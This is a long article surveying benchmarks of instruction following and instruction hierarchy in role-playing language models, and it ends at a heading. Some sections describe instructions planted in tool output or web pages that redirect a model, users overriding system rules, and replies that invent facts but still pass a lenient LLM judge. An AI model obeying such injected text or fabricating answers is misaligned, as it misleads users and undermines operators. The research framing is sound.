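If failures on different rules aren't independent, a model that follows each of five rules in 90% of its replies could follow all five in anywhere from 50% to 90% of them. The figure is 50% if the failures never coincide, since each rule is then broken in a different tenth of the replies, and 90% if they always coincide, since the same tenth then breaks all five.

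*SWE-IF* (2025) tests how well models follow instructions when writing code. Most advanced models scored below 50 with three or more instructions, which the paper explains by multiplying the success rates for individual instructions. Even the best model scored below 90 on a single instruction. But a model that followed each of three independent instructions 90% of the time would still follow all three 73% of the time. To fall below 50% with only three, it would have to follow each one less than 80% of the time. Either most of the models were well below 90 on individual instructions, or the instructions made each other harder to follow.

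### When rules affect each other

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, compared such predictions with real results. They gave models the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible rules and used a program to check whether the outputs followed them. GPT-4o succeeded 94% of the time with one rule. If it followed each of ten rules independently at that rate, it would satisfy all ten 54% of the time, but it did so only 21% of the time.

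Most of the error came from the success rates, because the model followed each rule less often when there were nine others. With ten rules, its average success on each was 85%, and 0.85¹⁰ is about 20%, very close to the actual result. Across six models, predictions for ten rules were off by an average of 34 percentage points when based on success rates for each rule alone, and by two points when based on rates measured with all ten rules present.

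Some rules in the coding tasks also interfered with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. A likely cause is that one of the other rules required the program to include the MIT License notice. The longest lines in a common layout of that licence have 78 characters, and adding "# " to turn them into comments makes them 80. A model could follow both rules by breaking the lines earlier, but copying that layout unchanged exceeds the limit.

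Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, distinguishes this kind of interference from the difficulty of following many rules at once. Rules are separable if each governs its own part of the answer and following one never restricts how the model can follow another. Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini replace certain words in meaningless text, with one rule for each word. With about 37 rules, the model got 95% of the replacements right, and its accuracy fell further with more rules. Adding rules can therefore lower performance even when none of them conflict.

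The rules in IFHierBench are partly separable. The words in the headline don't limit the words in the bullets, but both sets of rules depend on the same JSON object, so they all fail if a missing bracket makes it unreadable. Failures that coincide affect fewer replies, so the pass rate is higher than it would be if the rules were independent. Depth-3 prompts have roughly six times as many rules as depth-0 prompts, so they must average at least about six. With six independent rules, GPT-5.5's average of 67% would give a pass rate of only 9%, but it passed 35% of these prompts.

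More reasoning may help with long lists of rules. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both ran with high reasoning effort in IFHierBench, and Mao and Chen credit their better results at depth 3 to explicit planning. But IFHierBench did not test the same models at lower effort, so other differences could explain the results. Harada and colleagues provide better evidence. On ten flat rules, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 53% at low effort to 78% at high effort.

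### An emoji on an invented answer

In role-play, a reply has to meet other requirements besides the format rule. Suppose a user asks Evan how many websites use React, a popular tool for building web pages. The passages explain what React is but give no figure, so he should decline. One of the format rules that Lu and colleagues add to such questions also requires his reply to end with an emoji.

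The table shows four invented replies. The content is right if Evan declines because the passages lack the answer, and the role is right if he sounds like himself.

| Reply | Content | Role | Emoji rule | RoleMRC's nested check | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "React runs 38% of all websites, and it's still climbing! 🚀" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "I'd love to give you a number, but these passages don't have one, and I don't ship guesses! 🚀" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
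| The same reply without the emoji | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Based on the passages, I cannot provide a direct answer to this question. 🚀" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 38% figure is made up, but the reply passes RoleMRC's nested check because the LLM judge's instructions define a pass as following the added format rule. The judge is also given the conversation, but a pass doesn't depend on whether the figure is accurate. If the reply had to have accurate content, stay in role and follow the rule, it would score 0 × 1 × 1 = 0.

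The other scores do little to detect the mistake. A made-up statistic in Evan's voice would score well on style, and the knowledge score leaves out unanswerable questions. The multi-turn score includes them, but only after the character has declined once.

The published scores don't measure how often a model passes all three checks in the same reply. GPT-4o scored 68% for the knowledge boundary, 78% for style and 75% for nested instructions. If those rates applied to the same replies, between 20% and 68% of them would pass all three checks, or 39% if the results were independent. The scores come from different sets of questions, so the real figure could fall outside that range.

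Lu and colleagues could fix this easily. Their judge prompt for multi-turn instructions already includes the expected kind of reply, such as a refusal. They could add this to the nested prompt too, ask about style separately, and use a script to check for the emoji. Harada and colleagues did something similar with code, counting a program as fully successful only if it passed its tests and followed every style rule.

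The three results should still appear next to the combined one. Either a missing emoji or an invented statistic produces a zero, but in most conversations the statistic would harm the user far more. In a game that can't display a badly formatted line, the format error might matter more.

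## Instructions that build up or conflict over a conversation

Each prompt in IFHierBench contains all its rules at once. In a conversation, a user might ask Evan Brightcode for short replies in the first message, ban emojis in the third, and expect both rules to hold in the tenth. The user might also ask for something that the operator's system prompt forbids. Researchers have mostly tested rules that accumulate separately from rules that conflict.

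### How ComplexIF builds a conversation

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, automatically generated conversations in which rules accumulate. They took requests from three existing datasets and had a language model remove every requirement about the answer's form. "Write a poem about the sea in exactly 12 lines" would become "Write a poem about the sea". The stripped requests form a topic bank.

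For each conversation, a program draws one to three rules from IFBench, a collection of format rules that software can check. A language model playing the user plans four to ten messages that develop the topic without mentioning format. Another step rewrites the opening message to include the first rule and later messages to include any others. If the rewriting changes a number or a quoted phrase, the program discards the task, because the checker would no longer match the request.

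A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, then writes the assistant's side, and the simulated user adapts each planned message to the replies. After the last user message, the strong model gets up to eight tries at the final reply, and the task is kept only if at least one try satisfies every rule. The models under test receive the conversation up to that point, including the strong model's earlier replies, and write only the final reply.

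In one task, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that every sentence must begin with the last word of the previous sentence. The final message asks for a more timeless and elegant version without repeating either rule. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

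There are 1,245 of these program-checked tasks. Another 1,471 tasks have open-ended requirements, such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience. They average 6.8 requirements each, and LLM judges grade most of them.

### The cost of each added rule

The table gives task-level pass rates for seven of the 14 models. The last column is for the open-ended tasks.

| Model | 1 rule (%) | 2 rules (%) | 3 rules (%) | All program-checked (%) | Open-ended (%) |
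|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 32.4 | 22.8 | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 26.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 55.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 64.5 |

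With three rules, most models scored about a third as high as they did with one, whether their one-rule score was high or low. The two Gemini models scored about half as high. Average scores on the open-ended tasks fell similarly, from 75.7% with one to three requirements to 28.3% with 15 to 20.

The program-checked scores are low even with one rule, partly because IFBench's rules are unusual and exacting. The hardest one requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models never managed it. The filter also lets in tasks that the strong model usually fails, since one success in eight attempts is enough. The 48.4% is therefore weak evidence of whether Evan would keep his replies short. The relative drop in scores as rules are added is more useful to someone designing a character.

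Xu and colleagues also found that models followed each rule about as often with other rules as alone, between 33% and 40% of the time. They conclude that an extra rule doesn't make the others harder to follow and only adds another chance to fail. Harada and colleagues, by contrast, found that models followed each rule less often when there were nine others. Three rules may be too few to show this effect. The filter could also hide it, because a three-rule task is kept only if the strong model followed all three rules in the same reply. This would tend to remove sets of rules that interfere with each other before testing.

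Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0% to 28.0%. Without reasoning, moving from the 4B to the 27B version added only about seven points. Reasoning also lengthened replies from about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to more than 5,000.

The ranking in the table is rather unfair because the Claude and Gemini models ran with reasoning on, while nearly all the open-weight models ran with it off. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B would have beaten Claude Opus 4.6 and finished slightly ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

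### Fifty turns under the same rule

In ComplexIF, conversation length made no measurable difference to how well models followed instructions between four and ten turns. Models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules given just before the final reply. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), however, found a steep decline in instruction following over 50 turns.

Their 1,446 rules come from real conversations with chatbots. They include "Don't use any pronouns", "Speak in a Shakespearean style" and an instruction to talk like a character from the video game series *Danganronpa*. Three LLM judges helped filter out rules that suit only a few tasks, that models follow without being told, or on which the judges often disagreed. The questions come from 200 simulated people, whose descriptions Canaverde and colleagues took from PersonaHub, which also supplied RoleMRC's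 characters. Each person asks 50 questions over an imagined day.

The model under test writes every reply, and GPT-oss-120B judges each one against all the rules in force at that turn. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first turn to the fiftieth.

| Rules in the conversation | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule from the start | −26.1 | −10.5 |
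| Three rules from the start | −37.5 | −24.4 |
| One rule, replaced every ten turns | −22.7 | −11.5 |
| One rule, with another added every ten turns up to three | −65.4 | −40.0 |
| A random mixture of these | −27.2 | −9.0 |

The fall of 65 points reflects added rules as well as time, because those conversations start with one rule and end with three. Adding rules gradually also hurt performance in itself, since models did worse after the third rule was added than in conversations that had three rules from the start.

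Accuracy recovered whenever a new rule replaced the old one. Even at turn 41, models followed a new rule about as well as they had followed the original rule at turn 1. Models can therefore still follow instructions late in a long conversation, but they have trouble continuing to follow one they received some time earlier.

### Why the two tests disagree

SEQUOR's replacement results are evidence against the obvious explanation that ten turns are too few for the decline to appear. The last replacement comes at turn 41, so turn 50 is only the tenth turn under that rule, yet average accuracy by then is more than 20 points below its starting level. ComplexIF covers a similar span, but its estimate is a gain of 0.53 points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46. The 95% confidence interval excludes any drop of more than about two points between four and ten turns.

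The number of rules can't explain the disagreement either, since accuracy in SEQUOR fell even with only one rule. A steady error in the judging can't explain it, because it would make the decline look smaller. In a separate check, SEQUOR's judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of replies that followed a rule and wrongly accepted 0.7% of those that broke it. If those rates held throughout, a real fall of 30 points would appear as a fall of about 26.

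A better explanation is the earlier replies that each model sees. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote those replies. In the poem task, all three follow the rules and the user asks for a revision, so the model has a correct draft to work from. In SEQUOR, each question calls for a new answer, and the model sees only its own earlier replies. If it drops the Shakespearean style at turn 12, it sees an example of the wrong style at turn 13. Similarly, when GPT-5.3-chat simulated pupils in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, it repeated a mistake more often when it could see the conversation that had led to that mistake.

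Other differences probably contribute. SEQUOR used mostly smaller or older models, and its best one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost only about ten points with a single rule. Some conversations also exceeded the amount of text a model could read, so the software dropped the oldest part, which may have included the rule. This may have affected GPT-oss-120B, whose one-rule conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, but it can't explain the 54.5-point drop for Gemma 3 4B, whose conversations averaged 27,000.

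Researchers could separate the causes by rerunning SEQUOR with earlier replies that always follow the rule. Accuracy would hold up if the models' own earlier mistakes caused the decline, but would still fall if the cause was the age of the rule. Meanwhile, a developer could repeat a character's main rules every few turns. Canaverde and colleagues tested new rules, not reminders, but the recovery they found suggests that reminders would help.

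### Which instruction comes first

The model only has to keep track of rules that are compatible, but when two rules conflict, it has to choose which to follow. The usual ranking, with the system prompt above the user and the user above tools, comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. If the system prompt limits Evan to English and the user asks for French, he should stay in English. If the user asks him to summarise a web page that contains the sentence "Reply in capital letters", he should use normal capitalisation, because the page is material for the task and its author has no authority to give him instructions.

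An operator can give a tool more authority than this. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that requires the assistant to obey a permission checker. A game could likewise require a character to obey the software that enforces its rules. If that software reports that a door is locked, the character shouldn't open it just because the player asks.

A model might break a system rule because it followed a conflicting user instruction, or because it couldn't follow the rule at all. Tests therefore also need to check whether the model follows the rule when nothing conflicts with it. IHEval (2025) tested models with both agreeing and conflicting instructions across system prompts, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, performance on IHEval dropped sharply when instructions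 conflicted, and stating in the prompt which instructions take priority barely helped.

### A prohibition and a request to break it

IH-Benchmark has 2,323 conflict scenarios and 365 controls without a conflict. The conflicts cover 48 types of rule, such as forbidding a word, allowing only one topic or requiring a certain format. In the half where the system prompt should override the user, the user either asks openly for something the system prompt forbids or makes a request that would naturally lead to it. For example, if the system prompt bans the word "example", the user might say "example" is exactly what they want to hear, or ask for "a couple of examples".

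McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations five times each. On average, the models kept to the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, and to the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with text from a tool. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% in conflicts with users and 97.2% in conflicts with tools, while Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% and 61.2%. Success on the controls averaged 96.6% and 98.3%, respectively, so the models weren't passing by refusing everything. But the controls aren't matched one to one with the conflicts, so they can't show how much a particular conflict lowered a score.

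Limits on topic and stance held best against conflicting user instructions, at 93.8%. Rules that allowed only certain topics held 97.1% of the time, which is encouraging for an operator who wants Evan to discuss only the weather, and far above GPT-4o's result on RoleMRC's topic bans. Format rules held 84.5% of the time against users but only 49.8% against instructions in tool output. If Evan reads a web page that contains an instruction to answer in another language, many of these models will switch languages.

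The wording of the system rule also mattered. When given the same set of open requests to break a rule, models complied with a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. Strengthening the rule and telling the model to ignore attempts to override it raised this to 93.2%. A third version also specified the refusal the model had to give, and the score fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. The models may have kept the original rule just as often, because the third version required the scripted refusal as well. A fixed refusal would be a poor choice for a character anyway, since it would probably break the character's voice.

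Each of these scenarios has only one user message. McCauley and colleagues argue that longer conversations need a separate study, because the test would have to specify when a later instruction legitimately updates an earlier one, which is often the point in dispute in role-play.

### Comparing the same task with and without a conflict

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, used a closer comparison. Their test, XIH-Bench, has a reference condition with only the higher-ranked instruction and a conflict condition that adds a contradictory one from a lower-ranked source. The score is a ratio:

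compliance rate = score with the conflict ÷ score without it

Suppose the system prompt requires a bulleted list. A model produces one 90% of the time when nothing contradicts the rule, and 45% of the time when the user asks for a plain paragraph. Its compliance rate is 45 ÷ 90, or 50%. A weaker model that produces the list 40% of the time without the conflict and 36% with it has a compliance rate of 90%. The compliance rate measures how much the conflict changes the model's behaviour, so a developer also needs the two original percentages to know how often the list will appear.

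XIH-Bench covers format, a choice between translating a passage and answering a question about it, conflicting personas, and an access-code exercise. Each instruction appears in six languages. The table lists XIH-Bench's averages next to IH-Benchmark's.

| | IH-Benchmark | XIH-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Models or configurations | 32 | 13 |
| System over user | 84.6% | 45.2% |
| User over tool | 69.6% | 60.9% |
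| System over tool | Not tested | 56.1% |
| What the score means | Share of conflicts passed | Conflict score as a share of the reference score |

The two benchmarks' results differ on which kind of conflict is harder. The choice of models accounts for some of this, since XIH-Bench includes several small open-weight ones. But the test material must matter too, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 90% on each half of IH-Benchmark and about 61% overall on XIH-Bench.

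One likely reason is that a prohibition differs from an ordinary request. Many system prompts in IH-Benchmark forbid something, and at least half of its system-rule variants make explicit that the rule is firm. In XIH-Bench, the system prompt often assigns a task or a format, and the user then asks for a different one. A model could take "translate this passage" as the starting task and a user's question about the passage as the next one. Under the ranking, this would be wrong, but the model would be behaving much as it should when users change their minds during a conversation.

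Language had a smaller effect. Compliance was three points higher on average when the two instructions were in different languages, and it was higher in 12 of the 13 models. Moon and colleagues suggest that the change of language helps a model distinguish the sources. English instructions were also among the hardest to override. Evan's role may therefore be less stable if an operator writes it in Hindi for users who write in English than if the operator writes it in English for users who write in Hindi.

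### Models that follow the user over the system prompt

A model could do well on these tests without ranking the instructions, by always following the first one it reads, because the system prompt comes first. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by also putting both conflicting instructions in the user's message.

They used 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as JSON or plain prose, and past or present tense. Programs checked the replies. Each pair ran both ways round, so that a general preference for prose, say, wouldn't favour either source. All eight models followed the rules at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted. The authority effect is the difference between two rates:

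authority effect = rate of following the system rule − rate of following the same rule when both are in the user's message

A positive result means a rule carries more weight when it is placed in the system prompt. The effect was largest for Gemma 4 31B, at +45 percentage points, and was +20 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It was close to zero for Gemma 3 27B, probably because that model's prompt format has no separate place for a system prompt and adds the text to the user's message.

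Moving a rule into the system prompt made three models less likely to follow it, with effects of −29 and −26 for two Llama models and −15 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest scorer, followed the system rule in only 10% of conflicts. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports similar behaviour, with two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B following the system rule in 4% to 18% of conflicts before its method was applied.

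These are older open-weight models, and GPT-5.4's results show that the problem isn't universal. But hobbyists and small studios can still run such models cheaply for role-play. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a system prompt worded to stress its authority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's. A studio using the Llama model would do better to enforce important limits in its own software.

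### When a user rewrites the character

A user can get past a character's limits without mentioning them. One of ComplexIF's open-ended tasks has a social media strategist called Pixel, whose system prompt limits its knowledge to trends up to early 2023 and requires it to admit this when asked about later ones. In the fifth message, the user asks what is popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing Pixel, presented "the absolute latest playbook" without admitting the limit, though it met the other five requirements, including the playful tone and the emoji. The right reply was to admit the limit and still give general advice.

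Pixel clearly failed, because nobody had given it permission to go beyond 2023. The right behavior is less clear when the user explicitly changes the role. XIH-Bench's persona test gives the model one identity in a higher-ranked message and another in a lower-ranked one, then asks it to introduce itself. The model fails if it takes on the lower-ranked identity. In RoleMRC's multi-turn test, the user tells Evan that his knowledge is limitless, and the model fails if it keeps to the old limit when the passages contain the answer. If Evan's profile is in the system prompt, then in both tests a user is rewriting something the operator supplied, but they reward opposite behavior.

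The ranking of sources applies only after someone has decided that there is a conflict, so it can't settle this alone. If "Evan knows little about databases" describes where the story starts, a user who makes him a database expert is continuing the story, but if it is a rule for the whole conversation, the user is breaking it.

Changes that happen inside the story need no permission. A guard knows the plan once a player tells him, and a simulated pupil can learn subtraction from a good explanation. These changes leave the character's limits intact. The dispute is about changes that are simply declared, such as "You overheard everything" or "You understand subtraction now". Who would be worse off is a reasonable guide to whether the character should accept such a change.

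| Setting | The user's decree | Should the character accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| A private story whose characters the user wrote | Evan is now an expert on blood | Yes, because the user set the limit |
| A private story with the operator's characters and no rule about changes | The wizard can now read an ancient script | Usually, because it affects nobody else |
| A game with several players | The guard overheard the rival team's plan | No, because it would cheat the other players |
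| A teaching exercise | The pupil now understands subtraction | No, because the teacher is there to practise explaining it |
| A shop's assistant | The assistant is now a doctor | No, because the shop would answer for the advice |

The case for letting users reshape a fiction is strongest in private stories. People making up a story together routinely change its premises, and a partner who refused every change would be tiresome. The user's enjoyment is also the only enjoyment affected. If the wizard insists that he can't read the script because his profile doesn't mention it, the user's scene stops and the operator gains nothing. An operator who objects to changes can forbid them with one sentence in the system prompt, which most users can't edit. It is therefore better to treat the operator's silence as permission. OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it treats tone as a default that users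 may change.

Those who would keep the operator's role fixed can reply that users often can't see why a limit exists. A rule that a character knows nothing about medicine may look like background detail but exist because the company's lawyers asked for it. The model doesn't have the reason either unless the operator wrote it down. Operators also test a character before releasing it, and those tests lose much of their value if any user can replace the character in one message. A user could also replace Evan gradually, by giving him an interest in health, then a nursing qualification, then a job on a ward, and no single step would look like a replacement.

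For private fiction, the case for letting users change the role seems stronger, provided that operators can lock the parts that matter. The risk that a user gradually turns Evan into a medical adviser justifies locking medical advice, but not stopping him from learning the violin. Locks also seem to work fairly well in recent models, judging by the rise from 78.3% to 93.2% when McCauley and colleagues made the system rule firmer. When other people depend on the role, as in the game or the teaching exercise, the model should keep it fixed even if the operator forgot to lock it, as long as the prompt makes the purpose clear.

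As in RoleMRC, an instruction that lifts a restriction doesn't give the model facts it lacks. If the user lifts Pixel's 2023 limit, Pixel should still say it doesn't know about trends that arose after the model's training, unless someone gives it a source.

Neither IH-Benchmark nor XIH-Bench includes system prompts that invite users to change a rule, so a model that never lets users override the system prompt would do well on their system-over-user conflicts. RoleMRC's claim of limitless knowledge could help test whether models recognize when users have permission to change a rule. Researchers could add one sentence to each profile, stating in half the cases that users may change what the character knows and in the other half that they may not. They would use only questions that the passages answer, so that permission is the only thing that varies. The correct response to the same user message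 would then be an answer if Evan's profile allows the change and a refusal if it doesn't.

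## How replies are scored

Even when a test specifies in advance that Evan Brightcode should decline a question, his reply still has to be scored. The tests covered so far use four kinds of scorer, which differ in their inputs, their outputs and the errors they tend to make.

| Scorer | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based metric | The reply and a model answer | A number for shared wording | Low scores for good replies in different words |
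| Multiple choice with a refusal option | The option the model picked | Right or wrong | An answer the model might never have volunteered |
| Program check | The reply and a precise rule | Pass or fail | A pass for a bad reply that satisfies the rule |
| LLM judge | The conversation, the reply and written criteria | Usually 1 or 0 | Wrong verdicts, especially on close cases |

BLEU, a reference-based metric that began in machine translation, counts the runs of one, two, three and four words in a reply that also occur in the model answer. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares that match, then

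BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b is below 1 only when the reply is shorter than the model answer. Suppose the model answer to the platelet question is "Blood counts are well outside my stack, sorry. Try a doctor." One reply is "Sorry, I fix web pages, not people." It declines in Evan's voice but shares only the word "sorry", so it scores zero. Another reply is "Blood counts are well inside my stack. Try a salad." It matches the model answer on 8 of 10 single words, 5 of 9 pairs, 2 of 8 triples and 1 of 7 runs of four. With b at 0.90, it scores 0.32, even though it claims medical knowledge and gives advice, which Evan shouldn't do.

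Researchers usually pool these counts over a whole test, so one odd reply has little effect. Pooling doesn't remove the bias, because an answer and a refusal can differ by only a word or two. ROUGE, a related family of metrics for summaries, has the same weakness.

*Staying In Character* and *CHARM* use multiple choice, so they only need to check which option the model picked, not interpret its wording. But a model that picks Beth Harmon's chess teacher from a list might not have named him in conversation. The format also can't measure how well the model captures the character's voice. A model that picked at random would decline 20% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did in *CHARM*.

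A program gives the same reply the same score every time, and anyone who finds a mistake in it can fix it and rescore the saved replies. It is the obvious choice for checking emojis, word counts and required tags. Most researchers use an LLM judge for what a program can't check, such as whether a reply contains an actual joke or sounds like the character.

### RoleMRC's five prompts

Lu and colleagues scored RoleMRC with both reference-based metrics and an LLM judge. The judge had five prompts, one for each part of the test, each calling for a yes-or-no answer. Liao and colleagues, who later used the same test, describe all five prompts as working without a reference answer.

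A reply passes the knowledge boundary test if it correctly answers a question the character could know about or declines one the character couldn't. Without a reference answer, the judge has to decide where the character's knowledge ends. The label Lu and colleagues gave the question when they built it may therefore have little influence on the score. For example, a judge could reasonably let Jessica Thompson convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, although the question is labeled as one she should decline.

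Under the style prompt, a reply must suit the character and, as Liao and colleagues describe it, must not drift into narration. A reply from Evan could therefore fail because he sounds like an encyclopedia or because the model added a stage direction.

The judge gets the most help from the multi-turn prompt, which describes the kind of reply to expect. After the user tells Evan that his knowledge is limitless, the judge only has to decide whether he attempted an answer or declined again. The nested prompt covers only the added format rule, so a reply that invents a statistic still passes if it includes the required emoji. To pass the prioritised-instruction items, the model has to obey the operator's topic ban by declining.

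The table gives GPT-4o's scores from the original February 2025 paper. The pass counts are based on the test sizes that best fit the published percentages, and those sizes still need to be confirmed in the dataset. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval calculated with Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples.

| Part of the test | GPT-4o (%) | Likely passes | 95% interval (%) |
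|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | 67.67 | 406 of 600 | 64–71 |
| Role style | 77.50 | 310 of 400 | 73–81 |
| Multi-turn instructions | 54.75 | 219 of 400 | 50–60 |
| Nested instructions | 74.68 | 118 of 158 | 67–81 |
| Prioritised instructions | 28.57 | 12 of 42 | 17–44 |

GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures are more useful for understanding the test than for judging what models can do today.

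The paper also names two judge models, gpt-4-turbo in one place and another model elsewhere, so it's unclear which one produced the percentages, or whether one judge produced all of them. Anyone trying to reproduce the scores would have to try both.

Only the style prompt needs a judge for every item. A script could check many of the format rules. The other three parts mostly depend on whether the character declined, which would be easier to score if the judge were given the expected reply and didn't have to work out the limits of the character's knowledge. Scoring would still take some judgement, because a reply like "I'm no doctor, but people do say papaya" is hard to class as either a refusal or an answer.

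### When BLEU falls and style rises

Lu and colleagues trained LLaMA 3.1 8B with SFT and then with DPO. After DPO, BLEU fell from 0.178 to 0.106, a drop of about 40%, while the judge's score for style rose from 67% to 97%. With 400 items, chance could account for only a few points of that rise.

Both results can be correct. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the example replies, and the BLEU references came from the same process, which raises a model's BLEU score at that stage. DPO rewards a reply for being better than another, so the model's wording can vary more. For example, Evan can compare a full-stack developer to a shop or to a restaurant kitchen, but the BLEU score will be higher for whichever comparison GPT-4o wrote in the reference.

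The judge is the better of the two measures of style, but 97% may still overstate how well the model does. If the first version often added stage directions and the second learned to leave them out, the style score would rise even if Evan's voice stayed the same. A model could also learn to exaggerate. If Evan made coding puns in every sentence, he would be easy to recognise, but a yes/no question about style would not record that he had become tiresome.

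A blind comparison would help settle this. Readers would see a hundred pairs of replies, one from each version of the model, in random order, and say which model they would rather talk to. They should also mark which replies contain a stage direction, so the researchers could work out how much of the 30-point rise came from stage directions alone.

### Fifteen replies against twelve

On prioritised instructions, the older GPT-3.5 scored about 36% and GPT-4o scored 28.57%. If this part has 42 items, GPT-3.5 passed 15 and GPT-4o passed 12, which is weak evidence that the stronger model was worse at respecting operators.

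The 95% interval for 15 out of 42 runs from 23% to 51%, and for 12 out of 42 from 17% to 44%. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.286 × 0.714 / 42 + 0.357 × 0.643 / 42) ≈ 0.102

GPT-3.5 therefore leads GPT-4o by 7 percentage points, give or take 20. The true difference could be anything from a 27-point lead for GPT-3.5 to a 13-point lead for GPT-4o.

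The two models presumably answered the same questions, and comparing them item by item is often more precise, but even that wouldn't establish a difference here. In the best case for GPT-3.5, it passed all 12 items that GPT-4o passed, plus three more. If the models were equally good, three differences would all favor the same model a quarter of the time by chance.

A gap of this size would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance with about 330 items, again assuming the samples are independent. Lu and colleagues could have moved a few hundred topic bans from the training data to the test without much loss, although extra items wouldn't correct any wrong labels.

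The nested score has a similar but milder problem. It is based on 158 items, so each reply counts for 0.6 points, and two models have to differ by about ten points before their ranking is meaningful.

### GPT-4o's scores in a later paper

When Liao and colleagues retested GPT-4o for *MOA*, the topic-ban score and at least one other score changed. Their scores, reported to two decimal places, are shown here as percentages.

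| Part of the test | Original score (%) | Later score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | 67.67 | 46 | −22 |
| Role style | 77.50 | 68 | −10 |
| Multi-turn instructions | 54.75 | 46 | −9 |
| Nested instructions | 74.68 | 70 | −5 |
| Prioritised instructions | 28.57 | 66 | +37 |

GPT-4o's score for respecting the knowledge boundary fell from rather good to mediocre, while its score for obeying the operator rose from very poor to fair. Both new scores lie well outside the original intervals.

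Liao and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Lu and colleagues may have used an earlier one. The two tests also used different judges. In *MOA*, the same November 2024 version graded the replies, including its own. Bias towards its own replies should have raised GPT-4o's scores, but four of the five fell, so this bias can't be the main explanation for the change in scores.

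The items may also have been different. Some of the priority scores that Liao and colleagues give for other models, such as 0.70 and 0.58, can't come from 42 yes/no verdicts. For example, 29 out of 42 is 0.69 and 30 out of 42 is 0.71. They may have used more items, averaged several runs or allowed partial marks. The table also misstates GPT-4o's average as 0.62. Its five scores average 0.59, which would put GPT-4o level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of ahead of it.

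*MOA* also uses reference answers and a penalty for verbosity, but in the prompts that supplied rewards during training. Liao and colleagues report that they followed the original method for testing, so those two features probably don't explain the new scores, unless some of the training prompts were also used in the test.

The training prompts still show how much the wording of a judge's instructions can change a score. The knowledge prompt gives the judge a reference reply, and the character should know about the subject if that reply answers the question but not if it declines. This is an improvement because the judge no longer has to guess what Evan knows.

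But the same prompt also gives zero to a correct answer that is too wordy for a simple question, includes a lot of irrelevant material or mentions the character's name. It then gives a scale from 1 to 5, on which a reply that directly contradicts the character gets a 1. Taken literally, this means an accurate but wordy reply from Evan scores lower than one in which he claims to be a haematologist. A judge might sensibly ignore this, but each judge would have to decide how. Scores from this prompt would not be comparable with those from Lu and colleagues' yes/no question, even for identical replies.

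My own best guess for the fall on the knowledge boundary would be the judge, but the published numbers can't confirm it.

The original prompt lets the judge decide what a character would know, so judges with different ideas about this would score the same replies differently. The rise on prioritised instructions is harder to explain. Researchers could isolate the effect of the scoring by having both judges grade the same set of GPT-4o's replies with both sets of prompts.

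Liao and colleagues checked a second judge on PersonaGym, another role-playing test, which rates replies from 1 to 5. They compared GPT-4o with the 8-billion-parameter model they had trained. GPT-4o led 4.85 to 4.75 when GPT-4o was the judge, but both models averaged 4.66 when Claude was the judge. The choice of judge made a larger difference to the scores for linguistic habits, meaning how well the way of speaking fits the character. GPT-4o scored the two models almost equally, at 4.41 and 4.40, while Claude gave GPT-4o 3.78 and the trained model 4.26.

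Changing the judge turned a lead into a tie and a tie into a clear lead for the other model, so the researchers' conclusion that the results barely depend on the judge seems too strong. This pattern would be expected if GPT-4o gave higher scores to replies in its own style, although a single comparison between two models can't establish that.

### How often judges are right

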